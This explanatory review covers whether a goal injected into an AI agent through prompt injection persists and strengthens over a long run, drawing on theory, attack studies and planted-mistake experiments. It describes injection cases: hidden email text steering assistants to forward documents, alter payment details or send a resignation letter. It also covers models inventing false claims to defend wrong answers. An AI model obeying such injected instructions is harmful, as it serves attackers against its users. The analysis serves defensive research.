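# Whether an injected goal persists and strengthens over an AI agent's long trajectory

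## What it means for an injected goal to persist or strengthen

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can work through a task step by step, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and files. An attacker can hide an instruction in that text, and an agent that reads the instruction may act on it. Most research on this weakness measures how often an agent takes that first wrong step, and less of it examines the steps that follow. Once an agent has acted for an attacker, it reads a record of that act before every later decision. The record could keep the agent pursuing the attacker's goal, or make each further act for the attacker more likely than the last.

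### The agent loop and the transcript

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes to the user without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

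The transcript is the growing record of instructions, messages, actions and results. A tool call in Codex can add the model's reasoning, the call itself and the result. Earlier items don't change, so each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. Codex's requests are also stateless, meaning that the program sends the whole conversation each time instead of relying on the server to store it. Whatever the agent did at step 3 can therefore affect step 12 only through text that the model receives again, or through changes that step 3 made in the outside world. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in and produce in one call, limits the transcript's length. Near that limit, the program replaces the transcript with a shorter summary, which engineers call compaction.

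For example, a user might ask an AI office assistant to file an invoice. The assistant searches the inbox, opens the supplier's email and finds the invoice along with an instruction to forward the company's supplier documents to an outside address. It forwards one document and notes in its reasoning that the supplier needs copies. It still hasn't filed the invoice, and the folder holds more documents that it could forward.

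### Prompt injection

The attack in this example is a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) defines it as embedding malicious instructions in content that an agent processes, to make the agent follow the attacker's intent instead of the user's. The injection is called indirect when the instructions arrive in outside material rather than in the user's own message. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating this threat in 2023, describes the failure as one of authority, because the text of the supplier's email influences the assistant's actions as if it had the right to direct them.

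Attackers already hide instructions to AI assistants in invoice emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an example from research by the security company Barracuda. Hidden text in the email instructed an AI assistant summarising it to add a false priority item changing the vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker.

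An agent can pursue an injected goal alongside the user's task or abandon the task for it. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the reply. Sending that one letter completed the injected goal, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the goal would have persisted. A test of persistence needs an injected goal that takes many steps, such as forwarding every document in a folder one at a time.

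### Three carriers

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models each turn of the loop as an update to the agent's context and an update to the external environment of inboxes, calendars and file systems. After the assistant forwards its first document, the context contains two carriers of the injected goal, meaning things that could keep the assistant forwarding documents, and the environment may contain a third.

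One way an injected goal can persist is that the hostile text stays in the transcript, where the model processes it again before every decision. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTSYS* that this gives an attacker repeated chances. In their tests of undefended agents on four-round runs, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. This pattern fits their argument but does not prove it, because an agent that reads the text in its last round has no further tool call with which to comply, and tasks that introduce untrusted material early may differ from those that introduce it late. The figures also record only whether an attack succeeded at all, so they do not show whether an agent that complied once kept complying.

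An injected goal can also persist through the agent's own record. After the first forwarding, the transcript contains the call, the confirmation that the message went out and the assistant's remark that the supplier needs copies. The model now continues a history in which the assistant forwards documents and has a reason for doing so. By design, this history should have little influence. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates its weight, and according to Bolin the assistant's own messages rank below those of the system, the developer and the user. Whether models actually discount their own past messages this way is an empirical question, and whether the goal reinforces itself depends on the answer.

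Finally, an injected goal can persist through changes the assistant has made outside its context. The assistant may have saved a note about the supplier's wishes, created a mail-forwarding rule or sent a message that brings a reply from the attacker. These changes remain after the transcript is gone. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discarded the conversation history between sessions but kept the stored files, memory and application state. They found that 41.9% of attacks still worked from end to end.

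A remedy aimed at one carrier can leave the others untouched.

| Remedy | Email text in the context | Agent's record of its act | Files, memory and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or isolate the email's text | Removes it | Leaves it | Leaves them |
| Delete or rewrite the agent's own steps | Leaves it | Removes it | Leaves them |
| Restart with only the user's request | Removes it until the agent opens the email again | Removes it | Leaves them |
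| Delete the note or the forwarding rule | Leaves it | Leaves it | Reverses stored changes but cannot recall a sent message |

Wen and colleagues built isolation into the agent's design. Separate worker agents read the untrusted material and pass only values in a fixed format to the main agent. With isolation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time. Isolation presumably works mostly by keeping the agent from first following the injected instruction, so the result is little evidence about an agent that has already begun to follow one.

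### Persistence, self-reinforcement and recovery

A compliant step is one at which the agent acts for the injected goal. Persistence means that the agent keeps taking compliant steps after the first, whatever the cause. An observer can measure it from logs alone, as the share of later steps that serve the attacker. The standard attack success rate does not measure it. For example, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counted a run as a success if the attacker's target appeared in any consequential tool call, so a run with one such call scored the same as a run with five. Persistence can last for many steps. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that could steer agents through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, though the hostile text was present throughout and any of the three carriers could have sustained these workflows.

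Self-reinforcement is the narrower claim that the assistant's own compliant steps cause further compliance. It means that, with the email, the user's request, the tools and the state of the outside world held fixed, the chance that the assistant's next step is compliant is higher when the transcript contains one earlier compliant step of its own (p₁) than when it contains none (p₀). If a second and a third earlier step raise the chance further, the goal strengthens as the run goes on. If the chance rises after the first step and then stays level, later steps add nothing.

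Persistence and self-reinforcement can each occur without the other. If an assistant rereads the attacker's email at each step and obeys it nine times in ten, the goal persists even if the record of the assistant's own earlier actions has no influence on what it does. If acting on the goal once raises the chance of doing so again from 1% to 3%, the goal is self-reinforcing, but the assistant will still nearly always drop it.

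An agent recovers when it stops acting for the injected goal and returns to the user's task. For example, an assistant has recovered if it stops forwarding and then files the invoice, but not if it stops because the folder is empty or because it has reached its step limit.

### Why logs cannot prove self-reinforcement

The obvious way to look for self-reinforcement is to collect many runs and compare the next step after a compliant step with the next step after a clean one. Suppose an operator has logs of 100 runs of the invoice task. In 20 of them something about the situation makes the assistant easy to divert, and it complies with probability 0.9 at every step. In the other 80 it complies with probability 0.05 at every step. No step has any effect on another. The expected numbers are these:

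| Kind of run | Runs | Comply at step 1 | Comply at steps 1 and 2 | Do not comply at step 1 | Comply only at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to divert | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Hard to divert | 80 | 4 | 0.2 | 76 | 3.8 |
| All | 100 | 22 | 16.4 | 78 | 5.6 |

Of the 22 runs that comply at the first step, 16.4 comply again at the second, or about 75%. Of the 78 others, 5.6 comply at the second step, or about 7%. After two compliant steps, the rate rises to about 89%. The rate rises because each compliant step makes it more probable that the run belongs to the easily diverted group. Complying does not change a run's chance of complying later, and the share of all runs that comply is 22% at every step. An operator who could not see which group each run belonged to would find compliance about ten times as common after a compliant step as after a noncompliant one, and might well conclude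 that the first act had drawn the assistant further in. The higher rate at the third step would seem to confirm this.

Real runs do differ in this way. Rashidi ran GPT-4o-mini through 20 scenarios at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its choices, with the hostile text in the first tool result. The agent followed the instruction in 12 scenarios, read it without acting on it in 6, and finished before the text could reach it in the other 2. Repeated attacks also show differences between cases. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, with no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the first 25 would have succeeded in more than 99% of cases. Instead, about a fifth of cases withstood all 200 attempts, which suggests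 that some cases are much harder than others.

Economists call this the problem of state dependence and heterogeneity. People who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Working may change a person's preferences or opportunities, so that they behave differently from an otherwise identical person who has not worked. He calls this true state dependence, and it has the same form as self-reinforcement. Alternatively, people may differ from the start in ways the data do not record, and past work is only a sign of those differences.

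Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. In one scheme, each person has an urn with its own mixture, draws a ball and puts it back. An onlooker who sees a run of red balls can infer that the urn is probably mostly red, but no draw changes its contents. The invented invoice runs work this way. In another scheme, everyone starts with the same mixture, and each red draw adds more red balls. The two schemes can produce similar records, and mistaking the first for the second can lead to large errors. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, estimates that did not properly control for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect of past work. A real effect remained for women past their childbearing years, so finding fixed differences between runs in a set of logs would not rule out self-reinforcement.

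Comparing steps within a single run removes the differences between runs if each run's susceptibility stays constant, but an agent's situation changes with every tool result. The assistant may open a folder of supplier documents at step 5 that makes forwarding easier from then on, whatever it did at step 1. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) explains that state dependence, changing types and shocks that carry over from one period to the next all produce persistence, so a test that rules out stable differences does not identify which of the other three is the cause. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) adds that past choices can also affect later ones by changing a person's circumstances, which for an agent are the carrier outside the context.

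A lasting influence can also look in the logs as if it fades. When Rashidi moved the hostile text from the first tool result to the second and then the third, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 20% and then 10%. But at each of the two later positions, 13 of the 20 agents had finished their task before reaching the text. Among the agents that did reach it, 12 of 18 followed it at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Counting only these agents removes most of the first drop, and the samples at the later positions are too small to support much. Similarly, if an assistant's run ends soon after a single step that follows the injected goal, its log can look as if the assistant recovered.

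### Editing the transcript

An experimenter can test whether complying once makes an agent more likely to comply again, because the model's next step depends on the text it receives and the experimenter can change that text. The experimenter takes a transcript in which the assistant has forwarded a document and makes a copy that replaces the forwarding step with an innocent one but leaves the email unchanged. The experimenter then samples the next step many times from both versions. The difference in compliance rates estimates p₁ minus p₀. In the invented runs this difference would be zero, since an easily diverted assistant would comply nine times in ten from either version.

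Replacing the step with an ordinary one of about the same length, such as opening the accounts folder, gives a fairer comparison than deleting it or replacing it with a refusal. Deleting it also shortens the transcript, and inserting a refusal also tests the refusal's influence. The agent's environment has to match the edited transcript too. Otherwise, a forwarded message in the sent-mail folder will reintroduce the information that the experimenter removed.

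A test of self-reinforcement has to vary the agent's history while keeping the hostile text fixed. Zhang and colleagues already use the reverse procedure as a defence. Their system pauses the agent before it acts, restores the saved state, changes the untrusted material while holding the rest fixed, and checks whether the model still proposes the same action. It carries out none of the replayed tool calls.

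Theory can show when a model's own outputs should make later errors more likely. Experiments with planted mistakes or behaviour can show whether changing the history alters the next step. Long simulations, attack studies and case reports can show how long a wrong goal lasts in more complex settings, but they usually don't isolate the cause. Tests of remedies can show which changes to the context or to training return an agent to its original goal.

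## Theory: when a model's own outputs feed its later errors

In the simplest model of a long run, an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, regardless of its earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent completes N steps with probability pᴺ, so its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999.

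*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula by assuming that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step and independent of earlier mistakes, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. For a hijacked agent, the first assumption rules out self-reinforcement and the second rules out recovery. The paper's measurements contradict the first assumption, because the tested models made more mistakes when their history already contained some.

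In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) replace the constant with a hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given step if it hasn't failed already. The hazard can depend on the whole history. A theory of self-reinforcement has to explain why errors in that history would raise the chance of another one.

### Imitation and compounding errors

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text written mostly by people. During this training, the model always receives the correct preceding text, even where it would have predicted something else, a method called teacher forcing. When the trained model generates text, it receives its own output instead, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A wrong token can make the context less familiar to the model, which may worsen its predictions and lead to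 further mistakes that make the context even less familiar.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver rarely sees the car at the edge of the road, so it may steer badly once it gets there. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

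Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, and acts for T steps. Until its first mistake, the learner is in a situation the expert could have reached, so the chance of a first mistake at any step is about ε. After that mistake, its training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about T²ε/2. If the first mistakes fall mostly at the start of the run, the same average rate can produce up to T²ε mistakes. For a run of 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if they don't compound, about 5 if the first mistake makes every later step wrong, and up to 10 if first mistakes are also concentrated at the start.

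Training on the situations that the learner reaches can remove the quadratic growth in T. If ε is the learner's error rate in those situations, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, extend this to mistakes of unequal severity. They imagine the learner taking the first few steps of a run and the expert taking the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u times the chance that the learner errs at that step, where u is the most loss that one wrong act can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Over the whole run, the added loss is at most uTε. u stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one wrong act does lasting damage, which makes the bound quadratic again.

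Their method, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and retrains the learner on those answers. For the invoice assistant, an equivalent training example would be a transcript in which the assistant has already forwarded a document and the correct next step is to stop and file the invoice. A model that has seen only transcripts without such mistakes has no example of this correction to copy.

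Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which errors do compound. Their formula matches a process in which one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake makes the answers right again. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 wrong answers instead of 1. Mistakes are no more frequent, but the effect of each one lasts a long time because only another rare mistake ends it.

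### A hijacked agent as a two-state chain

The same idea gives a simple model of a hijacked agent. At each step the agent is working for either the user or the attacker. It switches to the attacker with an entry probability and back to the user with an exit probability. If both are constant, the long-run share of steps that serve the attacker is the entry probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. With an entry probability of 0.01 and an exit probability of 0.1, that is about 9%. Halving the exit probability raises it to about 17%.

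The exit probability is the chance, at each step, that a hijacked agent returns to the user's task. Self-reinforcement would make it fall as the agent takes more steps that comply with the injected goal. The table shows the share of hijacked runs that have not yet returned, first with a constant exit probability of 0.1 and then with one that equals 0.1/k after the k-th compliant step.

| Steps since the hijack | Exit probability always 0.1 | Exit probability 0.1/k |
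|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 79% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 63% |

If the probability of stopping is constant, the number of documents the assistant has already forwarded does not affect whether it stops. The goal then persists without strengthening, provided that something other than the assistant's own record, such as the email in its context, keeps it pursuing the goal. This condition is needed because a first act that permanently raised the chance of compliance would also leave the probability of stopping constant afterwards. If each forwarded document makes stopping less likely, the goal strengthens.

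As with Heckman's urns, the lengths of hijacks can't show which process produced them. Suppose instead that each run has a fixed exit probability drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.1, but most runs have a value near zero and a few have one near one. The runs that exit easily drop out first, so the average exit probability among those that remain is 0.1/k after k steps. This mixture reproduces the last column of the table exactly, even though no act influences any other.

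Wang and colleagues add a third state, irreversible failure, which could be the assistant leaking an important document. In their illustration, at each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% do. The probabilities are illustrative, but they show that recovery can greatly affect how many runs fail, even when the rate of first errors stays the same.

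Real recovery rates are harder to measure. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which agents noticed an error and went on to succeed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) also distinguishes between recovering from an error and recognising it, since ordinary work on the task can sometimes undo an error that the agent never acknowledges. An assistant might likewise stop forwarding documents because its next subtask is to file the invoice, without identifying the email as an attack.

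A two-state chain also leaves out much of what the model reads. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which models written reasoning as a similar chain, notes that language models condition on their whole context, not only the latest state. A hijacked agent may therefore behave differently with nine compliant steps in its transcript than with one. In *World Model Science* (2026), agents moved between correct and incorrect beliefs during long tasks. Their errors clustered in time, and longer runs allowed larger cascades, but the incorrect states did not strongly trap the agents.

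### Inferring the agent's character from its acts

One explanation for a falling exit probability is that the model infers from its transcript what kind of agent is acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) points out that a model trained on the behaviour of many agents correctly learns to use an agent's actions as evidence of which agent is acting, and so of what that agent will do next. When the model produces the actions itself, it may draw the same inference from its own output.

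Suppose the transcript could come from a faithful assistant or from one that serves the attacker, with starting odds of 1 to 99 that it came from the attacker's assistant. Suppose also that the attacker's assistant is twice as likely to produce each compliant act. By Bayes' rule, each compliant act observed doubles the odds. After seven acts the odds are 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%. After ten acts the probability is 91%.

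Even when the probability that the assistant serves the attacker is 56%, the chance that it complies at the next step depends on how often each kind of assistant complies. If one kind complies only twice as often as the other, becoming certain of the kind can at most double the rate of compliance. The effect on behaviour is large only when the two kinds behave very differently. In the invented invoice logs, easily diverted runs complied with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.05. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a run is easily diverted would comply with a probability of about 6% at first, 18% after one compliant act, 70% after two and 89% after three.

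This would be self-reinforcement, because only the record of compliant acts changes. This inference affects the run if the model makes it and acts on it, but not if an operator makes it from the logs.

Even so, compliance need not become more common overall. If the model samples its acts from exactly these predictions, each clean step makes compliance at the next step slightly less likely, which offsets the increase after compliant steps. The share of runs that comply stays at 5.85% at every step, while a few runs come to comply consistently and the rest become less likely to comply. An attacker can upset this balance by inducing the first compliant act or by planting a false record of one.

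The calculation also favors the theory by treating every act as independent evidence. Once an assistant has accepted that the supplier needs copies, forwarding a second document follows from the same misunderstanding and reveals little more about the assistant's character. The odds could then rise after the first act and barely change afterwards.

### Whether an agent's own acts should count as evidence

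In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model makes a mistake when it learns about its task from its own choices. Their example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize.

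The model now has to choose a box itself, and with no information about where the prize is, it picks one at random. The expert's choice depended on the prize's location. If the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it infers that the prize must be in that box and predicts success with certainty, but the true chance is one half.

The correction is to treat the model's own act as an intervention. In ordinary updating, the weight of each possible situation θ after an act a and a result o is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a). For an intervention, the middle term is omitted. The agent still learns from the results of its acts, but it learns nothing about the situation from having chosen them. In the forwarding example, the odds would stay at 1 to 99 no matter how many documents the assistant had sent, unless the results changed them.

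This argument describes how a model should reason, but doesn't show that models reason that way. It gives a reason to expect the opposite from a model trained only to predict text, because people's actions in the training data did reflect what they knew and wanted. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". When the model reads its own guess, it may treat the guess as information and continue writing as though Maxwell were the author.

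The mistake matters less when the context already identifies the task. If the model can see where the prize is, it learns nothing new from its own choice of box, so conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention. An agent's transcript normally contains the user's request, which should limit what the agent infers about its task from its own actions. But a successful injection makes the model unsure whose instructions count, and it could conclude from having obeyed the email that the email's instructions do.

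Training can also teach a model to discount its own choices. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates these delusions in the limit, and they observed that it reduced them in small models playing simple games. The proof covers only the fixed environment in which the retraining takes place, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a hostile email unlike anything in that training.

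### Recovery from damaged text

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model writes steadily worse when continuing its own text than when continuing human text, as it should if exposure bias always compounded. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia articles passages of 20 to 60 words, taken either from real articles or from its own output, and compared the next 20 words. Starting from its own output lowered quality by about 1%, and the gap did not widen with longer passages. Human raters also found a gap of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the new text fitted the old.

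He et al. then shuffled the words in the real passages. This lowered the measured quality of the continuation by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it may keep errors from accumulating.

Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They had it continue 50-token prompts to as many as 512 tokens and added up how far its predictions diverged from those of a reference model. The accumulated error grew nearly as fast as the square of the length. Compared with a model whose errors did not accumulate, GPT-2 made about 39% more errors when it sampled its words at random and 61% more when it always took the most probable one. The two studies used texts of different lengths, and He and colleagues judged a short new passage while Arora and colleagues summed errors over a whole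 text. A model can write a good next sentence even when its accumulated error is large.

Recovery from shuffled words is also weak evidence about recovery from a hijack. Shuffled text doesn't suggest any particular next action, but more forwarding is a natural continuation of a fluent transcript in which an assistant forwards documents and explains why. In one sample from He and colleagues, the model returned to grammatical sentences after a scrambled passage about an air force officer, but kept writing about the same officer.

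Translation models that write from left to right tend to be less accurate in the second half of a sentence, and many researchers had blamed error propagation, in which early mistakes cause later ones. Wu, Tan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) by also training models to write sentences backwards. If early mistakes were the main cause, the half written last should have been less accurate in either direction. Instead, the left half was more accurate in both directions for translations into English, German and Chinese. From German into English, the left and right halves scored 10.17 and 8.39 when the model wrote forwards, and 9.41 and 7.83 when it wrote backwards.

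Wu and colleagues then supplied the correct preceding words at every step, which is much like replacing an agent's compliant history with a clean one. Accuracy rose more in the half the model wrote last. From English into Chinese, for example, the gain was 2.64 points in the later half and 1.70 in the earlier half, so early mistakes did cause some of the later ones. But the right half remained less accurate even with a perfect history. The researchers attribute this to sentence structure, because the pattern reversed in Japanese, where sentence beginnings are harder to predict. The later steps of an agent's task may also be harder regardless of earlier errors.

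### The assumptions that divide the two sides

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that imitation need not get worse as tasks get longer. Older analyses calculated how much damage an average error per step could do. This paper instead uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in the run. The two behave identically until the first departure, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The expected loss is at most this probability times R, the largest total reward a run can earn. With n expert runs to learn from, ordinary next-token training reduces the expected loss to the order of R × log|Π|/n, which does not include the length of the run. Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner could have ended up with.

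The result requires that the expert's policy be among those the learner can represent, that the learner use the same parameters at every step, and that R not grow with the length of the run. If every step can earn or lose a point, R grows with the length and the loss grows in proportion. If the expert also makes some choices at random, the number of expert runs needed can grow with the square of the length. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to keep R fixed, the learner did no worse on longer tasks.

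The proof's most important feature for a hijacked agent is that it relies on the first departure being rare and allows for the loss of the entire reward afterward. An agent can therefore satisfy the bound even if it never recovers from its first compliant step. The bound also applies to situations like those in the training runs, and attackers can look for others.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop the condition that the learner can represent the expert exactly in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best available model differs from the expert by a small amount, measured over whole sequences, next-token training can produce a model whose difference from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to sequence length. They prove that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. Another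 method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Whether errors grow with length therefore depends partly on whether the model could have matched the expert, which nobody can verify for a large language model across the full range of agent tasks.

The theories also differ on whether all errors matter equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that these key tokens account for most of the risk of error. If a 1,000-token text had 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and no risk elsewhere, it would be fully correct 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be fully correct 0.004% of the time. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

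Their account makes long runs look safer, but it gives no reason to expect a hijack to end sooner. They suggest that when a model gets a key token wrong, the tokens that follow fit the wrong choice, producing fluent text built on a mistake. The invoice assistant's decision to obey the email would be such a choice, and its effects could last a long time even if serious errors are rare.

The quadratic bound and the horizon-free bound both describe a learner trained only on an expert's demonstrations. Developers now also train models on their own outputs, including by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results in its own attempts. The analysis by Ross and colleagues suggests that this should help a model recover from the kinds of mistakes it made and was taught to correct in training. Any benefit to a hijacked agent depends on whether those attempts included runs in which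 the agent had already begun to obey a hostile instruction.

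## Experiments with planted mistakes: repetition, false claims and sums

Mistakes are easier to study than injected goals because an experimenter can plant a wrong answer in a model's history and check whether its next answer is right.

### Repetition that feeds on itself

Early language models often got stuck repeating one sentence. To find out why, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated sentences up to 100 times in the context of a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They measured the probability the model assigned to each word of the next copy. After a single copy, the probability had risen for more than 90% of words. It kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. It rose even for strings of random words, though it rose faster for sentences that were likely from the start.

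Xu and colleagues reversed the effect by fine-tuning the model on artificial repetitions, teaching it to give each new copy half the probability of the one before. The probability then fell as copies accumulated. The share of duplicate sentences in ordinary generation dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model predicted human text slightly better.

Repetition became less of a problem as developers built larger models and improved their training data, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models set to generate text with little or no randomness, in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Several instruction-tuned models that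 don't reason at length rarely looped.

Pipis and colleagues also found that a model grows more confident in a repetition as it repeats, but they think this worsens loops that start for two other reasons. When the next useful step is hard to learn, a model may favour an easy one, such as restating a known fact. A model that returns to a similar point in a problem also tends to make the same wrong choice again. This second cause resembles the easily diverted runs in the invented invoice logs, where no step influenced the next. In one case, the researchers gave the text from just before a loop to the larger model that had taught the looping one. The larger model made progress, so the text alone did not force the loop.

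### Defending a wrong answer

A wrong answer can also lead a model to make false claims to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were whether a number is prime, whether any US senator met two conditions, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered before explaining. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a separate conversation it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

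When the researchers asked about such false claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own as false and ChatGPT recognised 67%. In the published version, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2, which recognised 94%. The results suggest that the models made many of the claims because their first answer was wrong, not because they lacked the knowledge. However, the researchers did not vary the first answer, and the separate questions were simpler than the original ones. They also asked only about false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" would have scored well.

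Asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But when each question combined three such problems, both models still got more than half of the questions wrong.

Later experiments changed the first answer directly. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put either "yes" or "no" in the model's earlier turn and then asked a different question about the same subject. For example, "Is chess a sport?" and one of the two answers might be followed by "Is chess a game?" The two versions of the conversation differed in a single token, and across 22 open models with thinking switched off, that token shifted the answer to the second question.

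For some questions, an earlier "yes" instead made another "yes" less likely. This can be reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in one small Qwen model, changing only the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed how the model used its earlier answer. A model's own output can therefore influence its next judgement without making the same answer more likely.

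Repeating a planted mistake gives it more influence. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) wrote wrong answers into the assistant's earlier turns and then asked the same question again. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this lowered accuracy by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems. Five wrong turns lowered it by an average of 36% on coding problems. In three small open models, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

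The small models also came to favour the planted answer. When Gemma 2 2B got a four-choice science question wrong, it chose the planted option 45% of the time after two copies and 94% after five. Choosing among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. The baseline was a fresh conversation, so the longer history may explain part of the lost accuracy, but not the growing preference for the planted option.

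Mistakes can also become harder to find as later work builds on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* followed 346 planted false claims through a chain of four agents doing financial analysis. The agents turned false figures into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72% of the false claims at the first stage and 51% at the last.

### A running sum with an edited history

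Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of a long history. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the tested models got the first turn right. By turn 15, however, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

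The models looked up single values and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long conversations. When the user supplied the numbers directly and the models only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. Much of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while also looking up values.

The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 50, the model has reported 53, and the next word is worth 10, a reply of 63 counts as correct. An early mistake does not make every later turn wrong under this rule, so falling turn accuracy means the model is making new mistakes.

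To learn why turn accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn reflects the longer context. A history with errors has the same number of turns and the same format, so any further decline reflects the errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models mostly avoided the first decline but not the second. With a perfect history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost always right at turn 100, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call the decline caused by errors in the history self-conditioning.

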